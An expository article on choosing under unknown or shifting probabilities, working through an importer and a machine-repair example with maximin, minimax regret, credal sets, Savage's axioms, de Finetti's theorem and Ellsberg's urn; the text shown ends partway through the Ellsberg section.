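# Maximising expected utility when base rates are unknown and the environment may change

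## The decision problem and the rules proposed for it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends on facts the agent does not know. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means choosing the act whose possible results have the highest average value, weighted by their probabilities. The rule requires probabilities, but often nobody has counted how frequently the event happens, and any existing count may come from conditions that no longer hold. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed other rules for such cases, most of which use a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

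### States, acts and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the usual set-up. States are the ways the world might be, exactly one of which is actual. An act assigns a consequence to every state, and a utility function assigns every consequence a number, higher for consequences the agent prefers. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2012) calls the acts open to the agent the "menu", because some rules give different results when the menu changes.

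A food importer has a shipment that may be contaminated. The importer can inspect it, for a payoff of 60 whatever the inspection finds, or ship it unchecked.

| | Clean | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 60 | 60 |
| Ship | 100 | 0 |

If $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ the utility of act $a$ in that state, the expected utility of the act is

$$EU_p(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s).$$

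If $q$ is the probability of contamination, shipping has expected utility $100(1-q)$ and inspecting has 60 for every $q$, so the two acts have equal expected utility at $q=0.4$. At $q=0.3$, shipping is better, with 70 compared with 60 for inspecting.

The calculation assumes that the agent's choice does not alter the probabilities of the states, an assumption that Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls act-state independence. This seems safe for a single shipment already on the dock, but becomes less safe once exporters react to the importer's decisions.

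### Known frequencies and degrees of belief

The figure 0.3 could be a base rate, the frequency of an event in a population before any evidence about the individual case. For example, the importer's records might show that 300 of the last 1,000 comparable shipments were contaminated. It could instead be a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the probability rules. An importer with no records can still have a credence of 0.3. Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with such credences.

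A credence and a base rate can differ even where good records exist. A bad smell from one container raises the importer's credence that this shipment is contaminated, while the base rate stays at 0.3. The expected utility formula accepts either kind of number and gives the same answer for equal values.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight sorted probability judgements by where they come from. Some are calculated, as with a perfect die. Others come from counting cases, as when an insurer tabulates fires. The rest are estimates made when no valid class of similar cases exists, as when a manufacturer decides whether to enlarge a factory. Knight reserved the word "risk" for situations in which the agent knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of cases, whether by calculation or from statistics, and "uncertainty" for situations in which the agent does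 not. He thought this difference mattered a great deal for business. Economists now often call uncertainty in Knight's sense "Knightian uncertainty" or "ambiguity" (Hill, 2018, *Decision under Uncertainty*).

Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, but he saw no difference between them for conduct when only one instance is at stake. One person knows only that an urn holds red and black balls, while another knows that there are three red for each black. If the first person has to bet, Knight wrote, that person must act as though the chances were equal. The distinction matters over many cases, because an insurer can turn a known fire rate into a fixed cost and nobody can do the same with a one-off judgement.

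Knight also saw that we need a further judgement, beyond the statistics, to be confident that past proportions will continue.

### Ways in which the environment can change

Machine learning has a vocabulary for the failure of that further judgement. A distribution shift is a difference between the probabilities that produced the training data and those that hold in use. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) writes the two situations as a source distribution and a target distribution over pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the outcome to predict. For the importer, $x$ might be the port of origin and the smell of the container, and $y$ is clean or contaminated. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

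$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y),$$

and the main kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes while the probability of each outcome given the input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Suppose that shipments from a cool port have a contamination rate of 0.1, those from a warm port have a rate of 0.5, and each port supplies half the trade. The overall rate is 0.3. If the warm port's share grows to four fifths, it rises to 0.42, and an importer who looks only at the overall rate should switch from shipping to inspecting. An importer who decides by port need not change anything, because shipping is still best for the cool port and inspecting for the warm one.

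Under label shift, the class frequencies $P(y)$ change, but each class looks the same as before, so $P(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. This fits cases where the outcome causes the inputs. In the example from *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025), prevention makes an infection rarer, but patients who have it show the same clinical signs. For the importer, an outbreak might raise the contamination rate from 0.3 to 0.5 without changing how spoiled food smells. The same smell should then leave the importer with a higher credence in contamination, because $P(y\mid x)$ depends on the base rate.

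*Survival analysis under label shift* defines concept shift as a change in $P(y\mid x)$ while $P(x)$ stays the same. For example, if the warm port installs refrigeration, the same papers will accompany much safer food. The importer could detect this change only from the outcomes, whereas the paperwork alone could reveal a covariate shift.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes covariate shift and label shift as probably the most popular assumptions, partly because they keep the computations manageable. It also reports the criticism that neither is enough by itself for common tasks, and analyses a broader class of shifts that arises when one follows the other.

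In all of these cases the environment changes independently of the agent. It may also change in response to the agent. If the importer inspects everything from the warm port, exporters there have a reason to send their goods through the cool one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the parallel case of loan customers who alter their finances to suit a credit-scoring model, until the model stops working. The standard notation replaces the fixed distribution with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that deployment can change both the inputs and how outcomes depend on them. Act-state independence then fails, and the agent has to evaluate each policy under the distribution that the policy produces.

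### From one probability to a set

An agent that cannot justify a single $p$ may still be able to justify a range. A credal set $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of probability functions that represents the agent's imprecise beliefs. Troffaes takes it to be closed and convex, so the importer's credal set corresponds to an interval of values for $q$.

Where data exist, they can supply the interval. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, builds a credal set from every distribution within a radius $r$ of the observed frequencies, choosing $r$ so that the set contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two states and $n$ observations one valid choice is

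$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 30 contaminated shipments out of 100 and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is about 0.15 and the interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.45. More data at the same proportion would narrow it. But the guarantee assumes independent draws from the environment in which the agent will act, so no amount of old data can reduce uncertainty about whether that environment has changed. To allow for change, Simeone draws a similar set around the nominal distribution. Someone has to supply the radius of this set, which reflects how far the environment might move.

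If the importer's credal set runs from $q=0.1$ to $q=0.6$, the expected utility of shipping falls from 90 to 40 across that range, while the expected utility of inspecting stays at 60.

### The rules

Maximin expected utility picks the act whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest:

$$\arg\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} EU_p(a).$$

Shipping has a minimum expected utility of 40 and inspecting has a minimum of 60, so the importer inspects. Statisticians call this rule Γ-maximin, and Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1989. Here the choice depends only on the upper end of the interval for the contamination rate, and the importer ships if that end is below 0.4. With Simeone's radius and a steady 30% contamination rate, the upper end falls below 0.4 after about 220 shipments.

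The minimum expected utility is a guaranteed lower bound only if the set contains the true probability. If the contamination rate were actually 0.8, shipping would yield 20 on average, below the calculated minimum of 40. This is a case of misspecification, in which none of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment.

A related notion is the least favourable prior, the probability function under which even the best available act does worst:

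$$\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \max_a EU_p(a).$$

For the importer, every $q$ from 0.4 to 0.6 is least favourable, because the best act is worth 60 throughout that range and more at lower values. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) states the connection with the worst-case rule in terms of losses. If the order of maximising and minimising doesn't affect the value, the worst-case choice is also the expected-utility choice for the least favourable prior. Inspecting meets this condition for every $q$ in the range, though shipping ties with it at exactly 0.4.

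The Hurwicz criterion in Hill's survey can soften the pessimism by scoring each act with a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility. Under this rule, the importer ships whenever the weight on the lowest value is under 0.6.

Minimax regret looks at shortfalls. The regret of an act under $p$ is the distance from the best act under the same $p$, and the rule picks the act whose largest regret is smallest:

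$$R_p(a)=\max_b EU_p(b)-EU_p(a),\qquad \arg\min_a\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} R_p(a).$$

*Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) describes the pairwise version of regret as the largest expected gain from swapping one act for another. At $q=0.1$ shipping is worth 90, which is 30 more than inspecting. At $q=0.6$ inspecting is worth 60, which is 20 more than shipping. The rule selects shipping because its largest shortfall is smaller. When there are two acts and each is better at one end of the interval, the rule always selects the act with the higher expected utility at the midpoint, which is 0.35 here.

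The remaining rules return a list of permitted acts, which may have several members. E-admissibility permits any act that is best under at least one member of the set. Maximality permits any act to which no single alternative is preferred by every member. In symbols they differ only in the order of the quantifiers:

$$\text{E-admissible: } \exists p\in\mathcal{P}\ \forall b\quad EU_p(a)\ge EU_p(b)$$

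$$\text{maximal: } \forall b\ \exists p\in\mathcal{P}\quad EU_p(a)\ge EU_p(b)$$

Both rules permit shipping, which is best below 0.4, and inspecting, which is best above it. When only two acts are available, the rules always permit the same ones.

A third act shows the difference between maximality and E-admissibility. Suppose the importer can also split the lot, shipping half and inspecting half, at a handling cost of 4. This pays 76 if the food is clean and 26 if it is not. Splitting beats inspecting at $q=0.1$ (71 against 60) and beats shipping at $q=0.6$ (46 against 40), so it is maximal. But at every $q$ one of the other two acts does better, so it is not E-admissible. Its largest regret, 19, is the smallest of the three, so minimax regret now selects splitting even though it is not E-admissible.

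Maximin expected utility can also select an option that is not E-admissible. In Troffaes's example, the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, and the options include a bet paying 4 on heads, a bet paying 4 on tails, a hedge paying 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a sure payment of 2.35. Maximin expected utility selects the sure payment, which is not E-admissible, although the three bets are.

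### Regret without probabilities

The older form of minimax regret, which Halpern and Leung credit to Niehans and Savage, uses no probabilities. It compares each act with the best act in each state:

$$r(a,s)=\max_b u(b,s)-u(a,s),\qquad \arg\min_a\ \max_s r(a,s).$$

With only the two original acts, inspecting yields 40 less than shipping if the food is clean, and shipping yields 60 less than inspecting if it is contaminated. The rule now selects inspecting, whereas the version over the credal set selected shipping.

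Minimax expected regret is an existing rule that falls between these two forms. Halpern and Leung generalise it by giving each probability function a weight. The unweighted rule averages each act's state-by-state regrets under every $p$ in the set, then selects the act whose largest average is smallest.

| Benchmark for regret | Range of $q$ | Inspect | Ship | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best act under the same $p$ | 0.1 to 0.6 | 30 | 20 | Ship |
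| Best act in each state, averaged under $p$ | 0.1 to 0.6 | 36 | 36 | Tie |
| Best act in each state | none | 40 | 60 | Inspect |

The two acts tie because regret is measured against the best act in each state, so it includes the expected loss from not knowing the state. That loss varies with $p$ and is 6 at $q=0.1$ and 16 at $q=0.6$. Adding 6 to inspecting's 30 and 16 to shipping's 20 gives 36 both times. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves the same decomposition for policies. A policy's regret against an oracle that knows the true environment equals the regret of the best policy for the prior plus the policy's own shortfall from that best policy. Under a single $p$, the loss from not knowing the state is the same for every act and cannot affect the ranking, so both forms of regret rank the acts as expected utility does.

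At the other extreme, the credal set contains every $q$ from 0 to 1, and both forms of expected regret give 40 for inspecting and 60 for shipping, as the state-by-state rule does. If the lower end stays at 0.1 and the upper end rises, the version with the same-$p$ benchmark ties when the upper end reaches 0.7 and switches from shipping to inspecting above that. Minimax regret therefore does not determine a choice until someone has fixed both the credal set and the benchmark. When data arrive before the choice, it also matters when the agent computes regret. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) distinguishes regret computed before seeing the data from regret computed afterwards, and the resulting criteria can disagree even with the same set of priors.

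## A machine of unknown failure rate: credences in place of known frequencies

A factory manager has one order to fill on a second-hand machine that came without service records. If the machine fails during the run, the factory loses 100. The manager can repair it first at a cost of $r$, and a repaired machine will not fail. Running it unrepaired has an expected cost of 100 times the probability of failure, so the manager should repair it whenever that probability is above $r/100$.

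Nobody knows how often this machine fails. The argument for calculating expected utility anyway is that the formula needs only a credence, which anyone who chooses consistently already has, at least implicitly. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti argued for this from bets in the 1920s and 1930s, and the statistician Leonard Savage did so from preferences in 1954.

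### Credences as betting prices

In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) present Ramsey's proposal as a reply to Keynes, who held that logical relations between propositions determine how strongly one proposition supports another. Ramsey doubted that such relations exist and treated degrees of belief as personal. He measured a belief by how far a person will act on it, in particular by the lowest odds the person will accept in a bet.

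If the manager would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the machine fails at a price of 0.3, the manager's credence in failure is 0.3. If the manager instead prices that ticket at 0.6, and also prices a ticket that pays 1 if the machine does not fail at 0.6, a bookmaker can sell the manager both for 1.2. Exactly one ticket pays, so the manager loses 0.2 whatever the machine does. If both prices are 0.4, the bookmaker can buy both tickets from the manager for 0.8 and collect 1. The manager avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Ramsey and de Finetti each observed that a person's prices are open to a Dutch book if and only if they break the rules of probability.

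Ramsey knew that money is an imperfect measure, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person and some people dislike betting, so he outlined a theory in which a person's choices reveal utilities and credences together. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading of credences and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. On this reading, the manager need not feel any particular degree of confidence.

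In a 1974 preface, partly reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, de Finetti wrote that a probability can express uncertainty about the future, an unnoticed past event, or even a calculation that nobody has bothered to do. The manager can therefore have a credence that a bearing has already cracked, even though that bearing has no frequency of being cracked.

The betting argument assumes that the manager has one price for both buying and selling. A manager who will pay at most 0.2 for the failure ticket, and will sell one only for 0.5 or more, can avoid every Dutch book without having one precise credence in failure. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, also doubt that the argument proves much about people who would lose. Their example is a person who prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, and pays a little for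 each trade around the cycle. They argue that this person has mistaken temporary holdings for final outcomes, and would notice the problem long before going bankrupt. The mistake is in the person's model of the situation and does not prove that the preferences are irrational.

### Savage's theorem

Savage's argument, which doesn't require a bookmaker, starts by placing six conditions on an agent's preferences among acts. Any assignment of consequences to states counts as an act.

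1. The agent can compare any two acts, and the preferences are transitive.
2. If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are. This is the sure-thing principle. If two service contracts differ only in what they pay when the machine fails, the manager can ignore what both pay when it runs.
3. Replacing a consequence with a better one never makes an act worse.
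4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
5. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
6. The agent can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing an act's consequence on any one of them would not reverse a strict preference.

Savage proved that an agent meets these conditions exactly when there are a utility function and a probability function for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The agent's preferences determine the probability function uniquely.

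The proof derives credences from comparisons between bets. Imagine a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, each equally likely to win. If the manager would rather bet on the machine failing than on tickets 1 to 29, but would rather bet on tickets 1 to 31 than on the machine failing, the manager's credence in failure lies between 0.29 and 0.31. A lottery with more tickets would give a narrower range.

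De Finetti asked in 1931 whether a ranking of events by likelihood always matches some probability function if it meets certain basic requirements. The main one was that adding the same non-overlapping event to both sides of a comparison leaves it unchanged. As Gilboa and Marinacci recount, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that some rankings on finite sets of states meet these requirements but match no probability function. The sixth condition is needed to rule out such rankings, which it does by requiring fine divisions of the kind a lottery supplies.

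The theorem proves that consistent preferences imply a credence, but it doesn't specify what that credence must be. A manager with a credence of 0.01 in failure and another with a credence of 0.9 can both satisfy all six conditions. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to calculate anything, since it concerns only the agent's observable preferences.

### From a sequence of runs to an unknown rate

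Savage's result covers sequences of runs as well as single runs. But 100 runs have $2^{100}$ possible sequences of results, and the manager can't form a separate judgement about each. De Finetti found a condition that makes the task manageable.

Runs are exchangeable, for a particular agent, if the agent's credence in a sequence of results depends only on how many failures it contains and not on their order. De Finetti's theorem concerns a sequence of exchangeable runs that could continue without limit. It states that there is exactly one distribution $\mu$ over rates $\theta$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every particular sequence with $k$ failures in $n$ runs,

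$$P(\text{sequence})=\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\mu(\theta).$$

Someone who believed that the machine had a fixed but unknown failure rate $\theta$, and that the runs were independent given that rate, would calculate the same thing, with $\mu$ as their credences about $\theta$. So a manager who judges the runs exchangeable will have the same credences about them as someone who is unsure of $\theta$, even if the manager denies that the machine has a "true" failure rate. The manager will also be certain that the proportion of failures would approach a limit in the long run, and $\mu$ gives their credences about that limit.

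For example, suppose $\mu$ is uniform, spreading credence evenly over all failure rates. The manager then has credence $1/3$ in two failures in a row, $1/3$ in two successes, and $1/6$ in each of the two mixed orders. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect their credence, but the runs are not independent. A failure on the first run raises the credence in a failure on the second from $1/2$ to $2/3$, which is how the manager learns from experience.

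Gilboa and Marinacci credit the theorem with giving ordinary statistical models a subjective foundation. It replaces the assumption that a fixed rate exists with a judgement about which orders of outcomes are equally credible. That judgement can be wrong. If the machine wears out with use, two failures in the last ten runs are more worrying than two in the first ten, and a manager who treats the runs as exchangeable will miss the difference. Exchangeability also covers future runs, so it includes the judgement that the next run belongs with the earlier ones.

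### The mean, the spread and the value of a test

For the single order, only the mean of $\mu$ matters. The expected cost of running the machine unrepaired is

$$\int_0^1 100\,\theta\,d\mu(\theta)=100\,E[\theta],$$

and any two distributions with the same mean give the same result. This agrees with Knight's view of a single bet on the urn.

The spread of $\mu$ determines how fast the credence moves when results arrive. The Beta distributions are a convenient family for seeing this. If $\mu$ is Beta$(a,b)$, the credence in failure starts at $a/(a+b)$, and after $k$ failures in $n$ runs it is

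$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ work like failures and successes that the agent counts before the first run. The uniform distribution is Beta(1,1).

| Distribution before any runs | Mean | Standard deviation | After 1 failure in 1 run | After 3 failures in 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.667 | 0.80 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.505 | 0.515 |

For any distribution $\mu$ over the failure rate, observing one failure raises the manager's credence in another by the variance of $\mu$ divided by its mean. If the variance is zero, the manager treats the rate as known and learns nothing about it from the results.

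Two managers with these distributions would make the same choice today but should pay different amounts for a test. Suppose a repair costs 60, so the threshold is 0.6. Both managers start at 0.5 and would run the machine unrepaired, at an expected cost of 50. Someone offers them three test runs in which a failure costs nothing. Under the uniform distribution, the four possible numbers of failures are equally likely and lead to credences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. After three failures, the manager would pay 60 for the repair instead of facing an expected loss of 80. Averaged over the four results, the expected cost falls to 45, so the tests are worth up to 5. Under Beta(50,50), even three failures raise the credence only to 0.515, so the manager would run the machine whatever the results, and the tests are worth nothing.

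More generally, information has positive value for an agent who maximises expected utility only if some possible result would change the agent's choice. Free information can't have negative expected value for such an agent, because the agent could always ignore it.

### When conditions may have changed

Suppose the machine has now completed 100 runs with two failures, and a repair costs 10. If the manager started with a uniform distribution over the failure rate, their credence that the next run will fail is $3/102$, or about 0.029. This is well below the repair threshold of 0.1, so the manager should run the machine.

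Then the manager hears that the supplier may have switched to a different raw material. The manager's credence that this has happened is 0.2. If it has, the old record no longer applies, and the manager's credence in failure is 0.5. The overall credence is the weighted average of the two cases:

$$0.8\times 0.029+0.2\times 0.5=0.124.$$

This is above 0.1, so the manager should repair. If $c$ is the credence that conditions have changed, the two acts have equal expected cost when

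$$(1-c)\frac{3}{102}+0.5\,c=0.1,$$

which gives $c=0.15$. The agent needs no new decision rule for a possible distribution shift. The shift is one more thing to be uncertain about, and it enters the same average as everything else.

More records from the old conditions would hardly help. With 20 failures in 1,000 runs, the overall credence in failure would still be 0.117, because the possibility of change contributes 0.1. A single test run with the current material would help much more. Suppose the manager's credences about the new failure rate are uniform, with a mean of 0.5. If the test succeeds, the credence in change falls from 0.2 to 0.11 and the credence in failure falls to 0.064, so the manager can skip the repair. If the test fails, the two credences rise to 0.81 and 0.55. The test reduces the expected cost from 10 to 6.8, so it is worth about 3.2. A reliable answer from the supplier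 about whether the material has changed would be worth more, about 5.6.

### Where the credence in change comes from

One could object that the figure of 0.2 is itself an unknown base rate. The manager has no count of how often conditions change, just as the buyer of the second-hand machine had no count of its failures.

If the supplier changed the material before 8 of the last 40 orders, the manager can use that record to support the 0.2. But the record is useful only if the supplier's habits have stayed the same, and counting how often suppliers change their habits would raise the same doubt again. At some point the manager has to make a judgement without a count. So does someone who distrusts credences and uses the observed 2%, because that assumes the next run will be like the old ones.

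The regress doesn't prevent the calculation. If the manager finds 0.05 and 0.35 equally credible as the right figure, the average is 0.2 and the choice is the same. Any further layers of doubt can be averaged in the same way. The spread of the figures matters only for learning, for example if the manager will see over the next few years how often the material changes.

The harder part of the complaint is about justification, but it helps that the manager only needs to know which side of the break-even point to be on. That point depends on how bad the new conditions might be.

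| Credence in failure if conditions have changed | Break-even credence in change |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.07 |

A manager who thinks any credence in change from 0.2 to 0.4 is reasonable, and that failure is at least as likely as not after a change, should repair and doesn't need to settle on exact numbers. But if the manager finds 0.1 and 0.2 equally reasonable, and has a credence of 0.5 in failure after a change, repairing has the higher expected utility at 0.2 and the lower at 0.1. The average of the two, 0.15, is exactly the break-even point.

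Gilboa and Marinacci give examples from both ends of this range. In May 2010 they entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart disease risk, and the estimates ran from 25% to 53%. Researchers have data on a great many heart patients, but they still have to choose the variables, the database and the method of estimation. For global warming there is only one planet to observe, the past cases are few, and present conditions differ from earlier ones in important ways. The manager's 100 runs resemble the heart data, but predicting whether the new material will behave like the old one is closer to the climate case.

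### Whether a consistent credence is a reasonable one

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that rationality involves more than consistency. They say beliefs should also fit the evidence, and that a stricter standard allows only beliefs that evidence or reasoning can justify.

Beliefs can be consistent and still be unreasonable. *Rationality of Belief* describes a graduate student who is certain of being among the best economists in the world. When the student fails an exam, Bayes's rule leaves that certainty unchanged, and the student concludes that the professors are not clever enough to recognise the talent. The student may still satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Similarly, a manager who starts with zero credence that conditions have changed will keep it at zero after any number of failures.

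Their more controversial claim is that it can be irrational to adopt a probability at all. They imagine a public talk entitled "Cydophines and Abordites". To satisfy the axioms, a listener who has never met either word must assign some probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. The listener could choose one half as a neutral value, but could equally well divide the possibilities into four: either class might include the other, they might be separate, or they might be logically independent. Giving these four equal probabilities would lead to a different answer. Any of these numbers would be consistent, but the authors think it irrational to choose one arbitrarily and insist on it.

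The stakes are higher in their example of a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. They deny that the official would be rational to pick a prior arbitrarily and act on it.

Gilboa and colleagues also question whether preferences can supply the missing credence. Savage's theorem derives credences from preferences, but a person choosing between bets on a nuclear war in Asia would normally first think about how likely the war is. They conclude that in unfamiliar cases the preferences depend on the credence, so the credence can't come from the preferences. For the same reason they single out completeness, the requirement that the agent can compare any two acts. Unlike transitivity, which gives a person a reason to form a new preference based on existing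 ones, completeness requires a preference without providing any reason for it.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Suppose a repair might not work, so that the machine could fail whether or not the manager repairs it. Each state must then specify the result of repairing and of not repairing, which makes four states. With two possible results, there are $2^4=16$ conceivable acts, and the axioms require preferences among all of them, though only two are available. The manager will never find out which state was actual, because only the result of the chosen act can be observed.

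Gilboa and colleagues suggest that the official or the manager instead either follow an established default unless there is good reason to depart from it, or use a cautious rule such as maximin expected utility. They admit that defaults can entrench the status quo and that maximin expected utility violates the sure-thing principle, which they find very attractive. They conclude that some situations may have no perfectly rational choice.

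The disagreement is narrower than it may appear, because they do not object to probabilities on a limited set of states, especially one the agent has met in similar problems before. The machine's failure rate under the old conditions fits that description well, but the credence in change fits it much less well, and the repair decision in this example depends on that credence.

The Bayesian approach holds that an agent should always have a single probability function. *Rationality of Belief* objects that this approach can't separate symmetry that comes from evidence from symmetry that comes from ignorance. In its example, you have tossed one coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, and you know nothing about a second coin, yet you give both a probability of one half. One of several Bayesian replies is that de Finetti's theorem does allow a distinction. If you start from uniform distributions,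 one more head moves your credence for the familiar coin to 0.5005, while one head moves your credence for the unknown coin to 0.667. The difference affects learning and the value of a test, but not a single bet. Someone still has to justify the uniform distribution for the unknown coin, which is the critics' main point. They argue that including the amount of evidence in the description of the states only moves the problem to the prior over those larger states.

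Another Bayesian answer is that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. After 2 failures in 100 runs, a manager who began with Beta(50,50) has a credence of 0.26 in failure, compared with 0.029 for one who began with a uniform distribution. At a threshold of 0.1, they disagree about whether to repair the machine. After 20 failures in 1,000 runs, the figures are 0.064 and 0.021, and both managers run the machine. This is a good answer for the old failure rate, provided that the prior does not exclude the truth and misspecification does not mislead the manager, but a poor one for the credence in change, because the manager has to choose before any results from the new conditions arrive.

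The manager still has to decide whether to repair the machine, even without naming a credence. With a credence of 0.5 in failure after a change, repairing is better if the credence in change should be above 0.15, and running the machine is better if it should be below. A default of always repairing will therefore be wrong for some values of that credence. This doesn't justify an arbitrary figure of 0.2, but the critics need to defend their proposals too, and if they propose a default, they need to give a reason for treating one act as the normal one.

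Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, make this point against theories that give up the sure-thing principle and treat a dislike of unknown probabilities as rational. They argue that agents who follow such theories may let sunk costs affect their choices, or may prefer not to receive free information. An agent who maximises expected utility with a single prior has no reason to do either. They set aside minimax regret and theories that drop only completeness, so their criticism does not cover these. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), they accept that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

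## Ellsberg's urn: preferring known chances to unknown ones

Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticise theories that grew out of a thought experiment by the American economist Daniel Ellsberg. Savage's theorem derives a person's credences from their choices. But Ellsberg described choices from which nobody can derive credences, and many sensible people make those choices and stand by them after thinking about them.

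### The four bets

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in a proportion you don't know. Someone will draw one ball at random. You choose between two bets with the same prize, one that wins if the ball is red and one that wins if it is blue. You also choose separately between a bet that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on blue or yellow.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
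|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many people choose the red bet from one pair and the blue-or-yellow bet from the other. These are the bets with known chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) proves that no single probability function fits both choices. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be the probabilities of red, blue and yellow. If you maximise expected utility and prefer the red bet to the blue one, then $r>b$. If you also prefer blue or yellow to red or yellow, then $b+y>r+y$, so $b>r$, which contradicts the first inequality. Every bet has the same two possible results, so the proof works for any utility function that ranks winning above losing, and risk aversion can't explain the pattern.

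The pattern breaks Savage's sure-thing principle because the two choices differ only in the yellow column, where both bets in a pair pay the same.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called the behaviour deliberate and orderly, even though no probabilities fit it. He also described a version with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people he asked would rather bet on red from the known urn than from the unknown one, and the same was true for black. Their credences in red and in black from the unknown urn would both have to be below one half to match those choices, so they would add up to less than 1.

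### How often people choose this way

Ellsberg asked colleagues to make hypothetical choices and gave them time to reconsider. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed Savage's axioms. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Savage himself broke them when Ellsberg tested him in 1958, and kept to his choices. The sample is too small and unusual to establish how common the pattern is, but it shows that people can understand the axioms very well and still choose against them.

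Laboratory experiments in the 1960s and 1970s found the pattern repeatedly. In a 2007 experiment, the economist Yoram Halevy asked subjects to price bets on several urns. One held equal numbers of two colours and another held an unknown mix. For others, a lottery with stated odds determined the mix, so multiplying the probabilities gave an even chance of winning. Al-Najjar and Weinstein report that 80% of the subjects were averse to ambiguity, and 84% failed to treat these two-stage lotteries as equivalent to simple ones. Among the subjects who did treat them as equivalent, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the rest were averse to it.

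The size of the effect depends on how experimenters ask. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995), Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked students to price bets with a $100 prize. Students who priced both bets offered an average of about $24 for the one with a known mix and $15 for the one with an unknown mix. Students who saw only one of the bets offered about $18 on average, whichever bet it was. This suggests that the comparison with a known chance produced much of the aversion.

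A single pair of choices is also weak evidence of how strongly someone is averse to ambiguity. Someone who is indifferent within each pair and picks by tossing a coin will show Ellsberg's pattern a quarter of the time. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, therefore looked for the chance of red at which a subject becomes indifferent. Someone who treats the two unknown colours as equally likely is indifferent within both pairs when the chance of red is 1/3. Someone averse to ambiguity still prefers the red bet when that chance is a little lower, and still prefers the blue-or-yellow bet when it is a little higher. The distance between the two points of indifference measures the strength of the aversion.

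Binmore and colleagues found that assigning equal probabilities to the unknown colours predicted choices much better than the rival rules did, and that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among experiments suggesting that the Ellsberg pattern is rarer than usually thought, although it still calls the pattern a robust finding for many subjects. Halevy's 80% is compatible with a weak effect, because a large majority can have a slight preference for known chances.

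### What the rules select

The evidence about the urn fixes the probability of red and leaves the other two open. If $\lambda$ is the probability of blue, the credal set containing every possible mix is

$$\mathcal{P}=\{(\tfrac13,\ \lambda,\ \tfrac23-\lambda):\ 0\le\lambda\le\tfrac23\}.$$

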